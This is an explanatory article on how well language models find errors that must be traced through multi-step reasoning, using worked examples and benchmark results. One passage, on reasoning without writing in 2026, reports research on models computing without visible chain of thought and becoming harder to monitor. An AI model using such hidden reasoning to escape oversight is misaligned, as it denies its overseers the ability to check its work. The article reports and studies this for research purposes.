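# Whether language models detect errors that must be traced through multi-step reasoning

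## What is a traced error, and how is its detection measured?

In an error-detection task, a language model reads a text, such as a pupil's solution to an algebra problem, a company's accounts or a scientific paper, and reports what is wrong with it. Some errors can be recognized from a single sentence. For example, anyone who knows where Toronto is can tell that a sentence placing it in the United States is wrong. Other errors can be found only by following the reasoning from one step to the next, and a model that catches the first kind may still miss these.

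A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It builds an answer by adding one piece after another. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* gives the example of the sum 2+5+4+5−12+7−5. That exact string probably never occurred in the training text, so the model has no answer to recall. If a user asks it to think step by step, it writes 2+5=7, then 7+4=11, and so on until it reaches 6, and each of those small sums is familiar. The reasoning a model writes out before its answer is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was an early example.

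### Traced errors and error depth

A traced error is one that a reader can find only by following two or more steps of reasoning, because it isn't visible in any single sentence. It can involve numbers, causation or a study's design.

A numerical example is a report that lists costs of 1,250, 980 and 1,470 euros, gives the total as 3,600, and remarks that the project stayed within its budget of 3,650. Nothing in the remark looks odd, but a reader who adds up the costs gets 3,700, which is over budget.

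A text can contain a causal error even if all its numbers are right. Suppose a hospital finds that its surgical patients lived longer than those who took drugs, and concludes that surgery works better, but its surgeons operated only on people fit enough for an anaesthetic. Fitness also lengthens life, so the surgical patients would have lived longer even if the two treatments were equally good. Statisticians call fitness a confounder in this case, because it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome.

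Errors in a study's design are harder to locate. Suppose a school gives every pupil a reading app in September, finds higher reading scores in June, and credits the app. That conclusion depends on how much the pupils would have improved without the app, which the study can't measure because every pupil had it. Because the fault is an omission, a checker has to work out what evidence the conclusion requires before it can notice that the study lacks it.

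Error depth is the number of dependent steps a checker must follow to expose an error, where a dependent step uses the result of an earlier one. In the budget example, the depth is two because the checker adds the costs and then compares the sum with the printed total. A further step, comparing the true total with the budget, shows that the remark about the budget is false. The wrong total is the origin step, where the error enters, and the remark is the exposure step, where its consequences become visible. These counts depend on how the work is divided into steps (adding three numbers could count as two), so depths are comparable only within a test that defines what a step is.

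### A worked case: black plastic kitchenware

In September 2024, the journal *Chemosphere* published *From e-waste to living space*, by Megan Liu, Sicco Brandsma and Erika Schreder. They investigated whether recycling had carried flame retardants from old electronics into black plastic household goods. They screened 203 products for bromine and fully analyzed the 20 most likely to contain the chemicals. One of the substances they found was BDE-209, which the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned in 2021. They estimated that people who cook with contaminated utensils would take in a median of 34,700 nanograms of it a day.

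They then compared this intake with the EPA's reference dose, a daily amount unlikely to carry a health risk, which for BDE-209 is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60-kilogram adult, they calculated a reference dose of 42,000 nanograms a day, but 7,000 times 60 is 420,000. Because of this error, they wrote in the section on health and exposure concerns that the intake "would approach" the reference dose (*How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic*, 2024).

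A reader who looks only at that statement has no reason to object, because 34,700 is close to 42,000. To expose the error, the reader must go back and multiply the dose per kilogram by the body weight, then compare the product with the printed 42,000. That is a depth of two, with the multiplication as the origin step. A third step, dividing 34,700 by 420,000, shows that the intake was about 8% of the reference dose, not about 83% as it had seemed. These steps require no chemistry, yet the error passed peer review and stood for almost three months, until Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University, redid the multiplication in *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, an article that *How did the press do on that black spatula story* (2024) dates to 6 December.

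The journal published a correction on 15 December, according to *Update study correction does not impact conclusion* (2024), a statement from Toxic-Free Future, the advocacy group where Liu and Schreder work. In the correction, *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) gave the right reference dose and changed "would approach" to "remains an order of magnitude lower than". They said the error did not affect the paper's overall conclusion, which concerned contamination more than exposure.

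The other number in the comparison, 34,700, was also wrong. A second *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*, published in September 2025, explains that Liu and colleagues had misread the formula behind it. The formula came from *Brominated flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils* (2018), in which Kuang and colleagues measured how much flame retardant passes from utensils into hot cooking oil. The corrected calculation multiplies the median level in four contaminated utensils, 250,000 nanograms per gram, by a transfer rate of 0.117 and a further factor of 0.27. This gives 7,897.5, which Liu and colleagues rounded to 7,900.

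| Version of the comparison | Estimated intake (ng a day) | Reference dose for 60 kg (ng a day) | Intake as share of dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 34,700 | 42,000 | 83% |
| After the 2024 correction | 34,700 | 420,000 | 8.3% |
| After the 2025 correction | 7,900 | 420,000 | 1.9% |

This second error took more steps to find. A checker had to open another paper, find its formula, decide which utensils the formula covered, take the median of their levels, multiply, and compare the result with 34,700. A simpler warning sign was the 2018 study's own median estimate of 60 nanograms a day for all brominated flame retardants together. More heavily contaminated utensils could explain some of the difference, so it was only a reason to check. In the week of the first correction, Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists* still described the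 exposure estimate as correct.

Language models were tried on the paper only after Schwarcz had found the multiplication error. According to *AI #95*, a newsletter issue from December 2024, o1 found the error in the ten-page paper at the first attempt, while Anthropic's model Claude needed a little extra prompting. Scalene (2025), a newsletter on peer review, credits the o1 demonstration to a post by Ethan Mollick and adds that it used "a specific prompt". The wording of the prompt matters because a request to look for mathematical errors already narrows the search a good deal. The people who ran these trials also knew where the error was. Neither account gives the number of attempts, counts the false reports, or mentions a model flagging the 34,700. The trials show that a model of late 2024 could, with some guidance, expose an error of depth two in a full paper.

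The episode nevertheless prompted people to try the same thing on a large scale. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) describes two such efforts. The volunteer Black Spatula Project had analysed about 500 papers. YesNoError had run its tool on more than 37,000 papers in two months, though many of the flaws it flagged had not yet been checked by a human. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) describes AI agents that find faults in decades-old papers. The number of papers scanned or flaws flagged is little guide to a checker's quality. The errors it finds also need to be sorted by kind, because a checker could do well on typos without tracing anything. The Black Spatula Project's list of targets includes typos and invalid citations as well as calculation errors and unsupported conclusions.

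### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose a checker reads 100 worked solutions, 10 of which contain an error, and flags some as faulty. Recall is the share of the 10 faulty solutions that it flags. Precision is the share of the flagged solutions that are faulty. The false alarm rate is the share of the 90 sound solutions that it flags.

| Checker | Faulty solutions flagged (of 10) | Sound solutions flagged (of 90) | Recall | Precision | False alarm rate |
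|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 6 | 9 | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

The checker that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, because its user still has to inspect all 100 solutions. Recall therefore means little without precision or a false alarm rate. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced a test built on errors in published research and reported both recall and precision. No model from 2025 exceeded 21.1% recall or 6.1% precision. At the highest precision, only about one in sixteen reported errors matched a known one. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures only illustrate how the two measures work together.

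The false alarm rate, which is the share of sound work that gets flagged, is easy to confuse with the share of reports that are false. The selective checker in the table has a false alarm rate of 10%, yet 9 of its 15 reports, or 60%, are wrong, and that share grows as errors become rarer. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* cites Nature for a "rate of false alarms" of around ten per cent in the Black Spatula Project. This could mean that one in ten sound papers is flagged, in which case most reports may be false, or that only one in ten reports is false.

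Long documents also make the false alarm rate hard to define, because a paper has no natural number of error-free items to divide by. A tester can count paragraphs, claims or whole papers, and each choice gives a different rate. Precision avoids this problem because it requires only the reported errors and a judgment of whether each one is correct.

### Naming the step

Localisation means naming the step at which an error enters a solution. Localisation accuracy is the share of faulty solutions for which the checker names the right step. Localisation requires more than judging whether a solution is faulty or sound. Random guessing gets half of those judgements right on average, but it picks the right step out of ten only one time in ten. A checker may also discover that a final answer is wrong by solving the problem afresh, without finding the step that caused the error.

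Tests of step-finding usually contain sound solutions as well, for which the right response is that no step is wrong. They produce two numbers: the localisation accuracy on faulty solutions, *a*, and the share of sound solutions that the checker correctly clears, *b*. The usual way to combine them is the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose the selective checker identifies the right step in only three of the six faulty solutions it flags. Its localisation accuracy is 3 out of 10, or 30%, and it clears 81 of the 90 sound solutions, or 90%. The ordinary average of the two is 60%, but F1 is 2 × 0.3 × 0.9 / 1.2, or 45%, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower number. A checker that accepts every solution has an ordinary average of 50% but an F1 of zero, and one that flags every solution also has an F1 of zero. Elsewhere in statistics, F1 usually means the harmonic mean of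 precision and recall. That is the same formula with different inputs, so an F1 from a step-finding test can't be compared directly with one from a test on whole papers.

### Planted and natural errors

All these measures require knowing where the errors are, and one way to know is to plant them. A planted error is one that experimenters insert into a text, for instance by changing a number or reversing an inference. They know its location and type, can make as many as they need, and can run the same checker on the original text to see whether it also flags an error there. They can also vary the depth of an error while holding the rest of the text constant, which is the most direct way to learn whether detection gets worse as depth increases.

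The weakness of planting errors is that the surrounding text may contradict them. If an experimenter deleted a zero from the corrected black plastic paper, so that 420,000 became 42,000, the text would still describe an intake of 34,700 as an order of magnitude lower than the reference dose. A checker could notice that contradiction without multiplying anything. In the original version by Liu and colleagues, the wording followed from the wrong number, so the passage was consistent. A planted error can therefore take less reasoning to detect than its designer intended, and a high score on planted errors does not guarantee a high score on errors that authors make themselves.

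A natural error is one that an author or a model made unprompted. Testers collect these errors from published corrections, withdrawal notices and readers' comments, or they have models solve problems and ask people to mark the first wrong step. Natural errors show how a checker handles real mistakes. But a collection from the literature includes only errors that somebody has already found, which probably leaves out many of the deepest. Its list of errors for each paper can also be incomplete. If a model had objected to the figure of 34,700 in December 2024, a tester working from the published correction would have counted a false alarm, but the authors withdrew the figure nine months later. Measured precision on natural errors is therefore often too low, unless experts examine each unexpected report on its merits.

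Publicity can also make a detection hard to interpret. The black plastic error has appeared in newspapers, blogs and the journal's own corrections since the end of 2024, so a model trained on that coverage may have memorised the answer. If it flags the 42,000, it may have done the multiplication or only recognised a famous mistake.

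## What is the difference between detecting an error by retrieval and by re-derivation?

A model can find the error in the black plastic paper by recalling the correction or by redoing the multiplication. Both methods lead to the same conclusion, but only redoing the multiplication would work on a paper that nobody has corrected yet.

A checker detects an error by retrieval when it flags a passage for conflicting with a stored fact or resembling a known type of flaw. It detects an error by re-derivation when it works out a result or step again from its premises and compares the outcome with the text. It can do this by re-solving the problem, which produces only the final answer and so can show that something is wrong but not where. It can also use step tracing, which derives each step from the ones before it and so shows where the reasoning fails.

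A checker can also compare two stated parts of a text without working out which is right. This consistency check needs neither outside knowledge nor a derivation.

### One trial report, four errors

An invented drug trial illustrates the difference between retrieval and re-derivation. Researchers enrol 240 migraine patients and give half of them a new drug and half a placebo. Fifteen per cent of the patients drop out, equally from both groups, leaving 204 patients, or 102 per group. Half of those on the drug improve (51), compared with a third of those on the placebo (34), a difference of 17 patients. A standard significance test gives p = 0.016, which means that if the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 1.6% of the time.

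Each row of the table describes a version of the report with a different planted error.

| What the faulty version prints | Route that exposes the error | What the checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| "p = 0.016, so there is a 1.6% chance that the drug does not work" | Retrieval | The sentence is a well-known misreading of p-values |
| 204 patients analysed in the abstract, 214 in the results | Consistency check | One of the two numbers is wrong |
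| Only the starting figures and the conclusion that 18 more patients improved | Re-solving | The answer should be 17 |
| 24 dropouts, then 204 patients remaining, then correct figures to the end | Step tracing | 15% of 240 is 36, and 240 − 24 is 216 |

Textbooks warn against the misreading of p-values so often that a checker can recognise it without looking at the rest of the trial. Anyone who compares the two passages can see that 204 and 214 conflict, but finding the correct number requires recalculating it from the 240 patients and the dropout rate.

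In the version that prints only the conclusion, re-solving the problem gives 17 but doesn't show what caused the error. The author may have used a dropout rate of 10%, which gives 216 patients, 108 per group and a difference of 54 − 36 = 18, or may have subtracted 34 from 51 incorrectly. In the version with 24 dropouts, two errors cancel out and the final answer is right, so a checker that only re-solves the problem would approve the report.

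Re-derivation also uses memory. A model that works out 15% of 240 probably recalls that 10% is 24 and that half of 24 is 12. This still counts as re-derivation because the verdict depends on the figures given for the trial. If the dropout rate were 10% instead of 15%, the same sentence, "204 patients remained", would be wrong.

A checker can sometimes show that an answer is wrong without finding the right one. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (Wu and Yao, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball cost $1, the bat would cost $2.00 and the pair $3.00, which contradicts the stated $1.10. The checker can reject $1 without working out that the ball costs 5 cents. This check is still re-derivation, but it works from the answer back to the premises. Similarly, in the trial, a figure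 of 214 patients would imply 26 dropouts, or about 11%, which contradicts the stated 15%.

### Why re-derivation takes serial computation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. One pass through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so an early layer cannot use a result computed in a late one. But if the model writes the result as a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next pass, where the early layers can use it.

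This matters for re-derivation because its steps depend on each other. To discover that 18 should be 17, a checker must work out the number of dropouts, the number of remaining patients, the group size, the numbers who improved and the difference, in that order, and then compare the result with the printed figure. The error therefore has a depth of six. Recognising a familiar mistake doesn't require such a sequence.

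He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turned this into a mathematical limit. They treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth is the longest path from input to output. Adding text makes the circuit wider but not deeper. They call a circuit shallow if its depth stays constant as the input grows, and they define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit of a given depth and size can reach on it. They then prove that if someone erases a model's chain of thought, or replaces it with text that doesn't depend on its content, then

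accuracy without the chain ≤ ceiling of the task

This holds for every transformer of fixed depth, regardless of training. Earlier work by Li and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that writes enough tokens can solve problems that no single pass can.

He and colleagues tested the limit on a task like following cups in a shell game. The model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and must give their combined effect, which is one of 60 possibilities. Small transformers that had learned to write down the running result solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 items. When the researchers erased the written results, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had learned to answer without writing down running results solved short lists but failed as the lists grew.

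The researchers also erased the written reasoning of larger, openly available reasoning models on two competition mathematics benchmarks, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This shows how much these models relied on their written reasoning. Nobody knows how accurate a model could be on these problems without it, so a better model might rely on it less.

How much can happen inside one pass? Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measured the longest computation a network can perform between one readable output and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound is

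11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of a report adds only 20 operations to this bound, so a long document gives the model more to check with hardly any more depth to check it in. The operations are elementary ones such as adding two numbers, and a single step of reasoning may use a great many of them. The bound therefore doesn't mean that the model can follow thousands of steps silently. Nor does the theory rule out tracing a depth of six in one pass, since its limits apply to chains that keep growing.

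The limit also matters less when a solution shows all its intermediate results. A checker can compare each line with the one before it, and a transformer can make these comparisons in parallel, so tracing many steps requires little serial depth. Re-solving the problem can't be done in parallel this way, and neither can working out whether the conclusion still holds after a mistake is corrected, because the checker has to carry the new number forward.

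### Reasoning without writing in 2026

Models have become much better at reasoning that they don't write down. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), this ability improves as perplexity (a model's uncertainty about the next token) falls. Some changes to a network's architecture also help. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for the same link with perplexity.

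The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working, in the research behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the hardest problems earlier models solved would take about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty and don't convert into a number of dependent steps.

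Part of the improvement may come from a different design. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from September 2026, The Information had reported that Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends the text through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which adds depth that readers can't see. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* says that the model reveals less of its "thinking" as a result. The depth is still limited if the number of loops is fixed, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that in recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from each token to the next, the available depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

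These results make it harder to tell how a model found an error. If an older model flagged a deep error immediately, with no written working, retrieval was the natural explanation, but GPT-6 Astra might have done the calculation without writing it down. AISI's problems tested solving problems, not checking solutions, but solving a problem again is one way to check a solution, so the ability should carry over at least in part.

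### How small mistakes add up

Depth also costs accuracy. Suppose a checker has to follow *k* steps and handles each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it gets the whole trace right is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*^*k*

| Accuracy per step (*p*) | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
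| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A difference that is barely noticeable over two steps becomes large over ten. The formula also explains why false alarms are common in long texts. If a checker judges each sound step correctly 98% of the time, it raises a false alarm on 18% of sound solutions with ten steps and 64% of those with 50.

When a solution prints every intermediate result, the checker only has to judge the faulty step correctly to catch a single error, so recall need not depend on the solution's length. If the checker has to supply missing steps itself, an error in any of them can spoil the comparison, so recall should follow *p*^*k*.

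The independence assumption is the weakest part of the model. Difficulty usually varies between problems, which makes successes cluster. Suppose a checker gets every step right in algebra and 80% of steps right in probability, and a test is split equally between the two subjects. Its average accuracy per step is 90%, which suggests a success rate of 35% over ten steps. That is an underestimate, because the checker gets all the algebra traces right and 11% of the probability traces, or about 55% overall.

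Models can also recheck their work. If a second pass repairs 80% of the errors made by a checker with *p* = 0.90, its accuracy per step rises to 0.98, and its success over ten steps rises from 35% to 82%. This assumes the second pass doesn't repeat the systematic errors of the first. A checker that has learned a formula wrongly will misapply it again at every step that uses it. Accuracy per step may also fall as a text gets longer, in which case *p*^*k* overestimates success if *p* was measured on short problems.

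### What each route predicts

A tester usually sees only a verdict, but the routes should respond differently when the conditions change.

| Change | Retrieval | Consistency check | Re-solving | Step tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The material is less familiar | Recall falls sharply | Little change | Little change if the steps stay easy | Little change if the steps stay easy |
| The error is deeper | Little change if the wording still looks suspicious | Little change if the text still contradicts itself | Recall falls | Recall falls if intermediate results are missing |
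| The checker has no room to write | Little change | Little change | Recall falls, especially for deep errors | Recall falls if intermediate results are missing |
| The checker can't solve the problem | Little change | Little change | Detection mostly fails | Detection may survive, since one step can be easier than the whole |

An experiment could vary all four conditions on the same material. A tester would write two versions of the trial that both contain the sentence "204 patients remained" but give different dropout rates, 15% in one and 10% in the other. The sentence is right in one version and wrong in the other, so a checker can't judge both versions correctly just by recognising the sentence. To increase the depth, the tester would leave out the intermediate figures and print only the final difference of 17, which should be 18 if the rate is 10%. To vary familiarity, the tester would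 build a matching pair from a famous trial whose figures appear in many texts.

The same checker would judge every version twice, once with a written chain of thought and once with an immediate verdict. In a separate conversation, it would also solve each problem from the premises. Retrieval would be the better explanation if the share of errors caught depended on familiarity and hardly at all on the error's depth or on whether the checker could write out its reasoning. Re-derivation would be the better explanation if the checker caught deep errors mainly when it could write out its reasoning, and mainly on problems it could solve.

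Forbidding a model such as GPT-6 Astra to write out its reasoning may make little difference when an error is six steps deep. The tester would first have to find out how deep a problem the model can solve silently, and then use deeper errors.

Altering a famous puzzle can make retrieval and re-derivation give opposite verdicts. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the well-known wrong answer is 10 cents. If the puzzle is changed to say that the bat costs $1.00, rather than $1.00 more than the ball, 10 cents becomes correct. A checker that relies on memory will reject that answer, while one that does the subtraction will accept it. The opposite test keeps the original wording but raises the total from $1.10 to $1.30, so the ball costs 15 cents and the remembered answer of 5 cents is wrong.

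These results also need careful interpretation. A checker that rejects the 10 cents may have treated the missing words as a typo and solved the original puzzle. A checker that accepts it may have been trained on the altered version, since popular alterations spread too. Using new numbers makes such prior exposure less likely, and testing many alterations is more informative than testing one. A later section covers causal questions whose true answers contradict common sense, which use the same idea.

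### Do models check better when they can solve the problem?

If a model checks answers by re-solving the problems, it should be better at checking problems it can solve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared solving and checking in 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Some sets tested mathematics, logic puzzles or symbolic calculation, and others relied on factual or specialist knowledge. Each model solved the problems, then judged its own and other models' answers, writing out its reasoning before declaring each answer correct or incorrect.

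Models that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately. This is what we would expect if models check answers by re-solving the problems, but a stronger model could be better at both tasks for unrelated reasons. A better test would compare a single model's verdicts on questions it can answer with its verdicts on questions it can't. Another test, discussed in a later section, would give the checker a reference solution. If its verdicts improved sharply, its failure to solve the problem had probably been limiting its accuracy.

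Lu and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, and slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. They also found that models accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were similar to their own.

Re-solving would produce this pattern, because a checker that repeats the solver's slip reaches the same wrong answer and finds no error. But a checker that never re-derived anything might also miss the error if it tended to accept text that looked like its own. The data don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a check by the same model is less independent than assumed in the calculation with 80% of slips repaired.

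To measure how useful a checker is, Lu and colleagues imagined a system that keeps generating answers until the checker accepts one. They define

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a checker accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted answers, or 82%, are correct, a gain of 22 percentage points over the solver's 60%. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers. One likely reason is that reasoning models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs, compared with 1–2% for two older model families.

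The gains also varied by task, and were larger for Sudoku, 3SAT (a logic problem) and two sets of mathematics problems than for questions that rely on knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid takes far less work to check than to fill in, because the checker only has to look for repeated numbers. A factual question offers no such advantage, because a model needs the same fact to answer it as to check an answer. Lu and colleagues saw no shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, and it was not among the tasks with large gains. AIME was an outlier, and they suggest that some models may have been trained on similar problems. If so, familiarity could account for part of what looks like re-derivation there.

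Wu and Yao found a related difference between calculation and knowledge. They gave models a problem with an arbitrary answer, such as "1" for every mathematics problem, and asked them to check it before solving the problem. The models solved more problems this way than when simply asked to think step by step. The improvement was much larger in mathematics than on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wu and Yao think the method helps because a failed check forces the model to write out a condition it might otherwise have overlooked, such as the $3.00 total in the bat-and-ball puzzle. The models also wrote 20–50% more text, which may itself have helped.

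Written checking can take far more compute than that. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared it with majority voting, in which a model re-solves a problem many times and takes the most common answer. The checks used to train the checker tended to be longer than the solutions, because they went through several steps before reaching a verdict, so the researchers allowed each check twice as many tokens as a solution. At that rate, checking one solution 32 times takes as much compute as writing 64 more solutions.

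When an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta was tested on high-school competition problems, checking needed eight times as much computation as majority voting to reach the same success rate, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. Checking was most worthwhile on the hardest problems, where the most common answer is more likely to be wrong. The models in these three studies are mostly small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the ratios may have changed. The extra computation still gives developers a reason to limit how much a checker writes, which leaves it to rely on retrieval, consistency checks or whatever it can derive without writing out the steps.

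A verdict on a whole answer can't show whether the checker traced the steps or only re-solved the problem. Testing whether it traced them requires worked solutions in which someone has marked the first mistake.

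## Can models find the first wrong step in a worked solution?

In the usual test, a model is given a problem and a solution in numbered steps. It must name the first wrong step, or answer "no error" if every step is correct. Testers ask only for the first wrong step because the steps after it are hard to label. If step 3 is wrong and step 4 follows correctly from it, people can reasonably disagree about whether step 4 is also wrong.

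### Tests from 2023 to 2025

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 puzzle solutions written by Google's PaLM 2. The puzzles involve sorting words, tracking objects as they change places, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. In one solution, PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically and leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, which a careful reader can notice without any expertise. For four of the five puzzle types, at least three people read each solution, and their agreement on where the first mistake was scored about 0.98 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement.

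The best model, GPT-4, gave the right response for only 52.9% of the solutions. Models found it easier to repair mistakes than to find them. When the researchers gave a model the location of the first mistake and had it continue from there, final answers improved on all five puzzle types, with little harm to answers that were already right.

GPT-4 scored highest when it judged each step yes or no without writing out its reasoning. Writing out reasoning for each step lowered its overall score to 43.4%, but the effect varied by puzzle. Its score rose from 65% to 91% on tracking objects, which resembles the shell-game task in the last section and requires keeping a running result, but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. Across the models, longer checking also came with more false alarms on error-free solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra judgement gives a model another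 chance to report a mistake that isn't there.

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the task to 5,975 solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and programming. Annotators recorded whether each solution was right and, if not, where it first went wrong and why. A model's score combines its performance on all three questions, and guessing at random whether solutions are right would earn about zero for that part. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, with 58.9 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 45.8.

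One of their experiments separated failures to recognize that a solution was wrong from failures to locate the error. The researchers used only wrong solutions and compared how accurately models located the error with and without being told there was one. The warning raised Llama3-70B's accuracy from 14.5% to 34.6%, so that model had often failed because it did not recognize that the solution was wrong. The warning barely helped GPT-4-Turbo, whose accuracy rose from 40.9% to 41.6%.

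ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, covers mathematics from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe it as a test of finding the first error, using errors that models made naturally and that people labeled. ProcessBench's main score is the step-finding F1 defined in the first section.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that a checker using only the position of steps could identify the first wrong step in 19–23% of faulty ProcessBench solutions. Two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, scored about 50% on grade-school problems but only 32–33% on Omni-MATH, one of the olympiad-level sets. The models were clearly using the content of the steps, but on the harder problems this gained them only about ten percentage points over guessing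 from position.

In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce. Their test, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 of these chains, averaging about 4,400 tokens and divided into sections. Annotators marked every faulty section, and a checker has to list them all. GPT-4-turbo did best, with 57% recall, 37% precision and an F1 (here based on precision and recall) of 40.8. The reasoning model o1-preview had an F1 of only 27.0.

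Scores on DeltaBench fell as the chains grew longer. They also varied by type of error. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. A reader can often spot a calculation error from the line it appears in, but must compare the plan with what the problem requires to spot a bad strategy.

### Which tests are close to solved?

The grade-school part of ProcessBench is the closest to being solved. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, used the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 in a multi-stage checking procedure. On 400 solutions, it found the first error in 80.7% of the flawed ones and recognized 95.3% of the correct ones as correct, for an F1 of 87. A stronger model could probably score higher.

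Harder mathematics left more room for improvement. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 problems from olympiads held in 2024 or later. Mathematically trained annotators spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They rejected steps that contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

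The table gives F1 scores for judging whether a whole solution is sound and for naming the first wrong step.

| Checker | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2 | 2.5 |

Every checker was better at judging the solution than at finding the first wrong step, by 20 points for GPT-5. Llama-3.3-70B accepted nearly everything. On the second task, its two accuracies averaged 49.4%, but its F1 was 2.5. Pandit and colleagues explain that weak checkers marked nearly every step as correct.

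These results date from October 2025, and GPT-5 has had several successors. Judging whole olympiad solutions may be close to solved by now. Models were weaker at naming the first wrong step, and it is less certain how much the newest ones have improved at that.

First-error tests now extend beyond mathematics. Wang and colleagues tested four open models on 450 chains of medical reasoning, half of them with a planted error. The best combination of model and method located 40% of the errors and correctly accepted 71% of the error-free chains, for an F1 of 51. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) applies the task to AI agents that use tools, and covers 20 models, including GPT-5.2. Its first-error score is the share of all runs, with or without errors, for which the checker gives the right response. This score is hard to compare with an F1 because a checker that never reports an error still gets a score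 equal to the share of error-free runs.

### When re-solving looks like step tracing

A checker can do well on these tests without judging the steps one by one. If it re-solves the problem and gets a different answer, it can look for the first number in the solution that doesn't appear in its own working. This finds the right step when both solutions use the same method, but the checker may have to guess when the methods differ.

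A checker that always knew whether the final answer was right, but had to guess which step was wrong, would get an F1 of roughly 33% (2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2). This assumes that every faulty solution has a wrong answer, so the checker clears all the sound solutions, and that guessing from position finds the first wrong step in about 20% of the faulty ones. An F1 of 87% therefore requires much more than re-solving and guessing, but it could still come partly from matching numbers.

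Solutions with a wrong step and a right answer, like the drug trial with 24 dropouts in the last section, are a better test. They can be common. BIG-Bench Mistake includes 300 logical deduction puzzles, and PaLM 2 answered 255 of them wrongly and 45 correctly. Annotators found a mistake in 294 of the 300 solutions, so at least 39 of the 45 solutions with right answers contained one. A tester could report recall separately for solutions with right answers and those with wrong answers. If a checker caught most of the mistakes in solutions with wrong answers but few in those with right answers, it would probably be relying on re-solving the problems.

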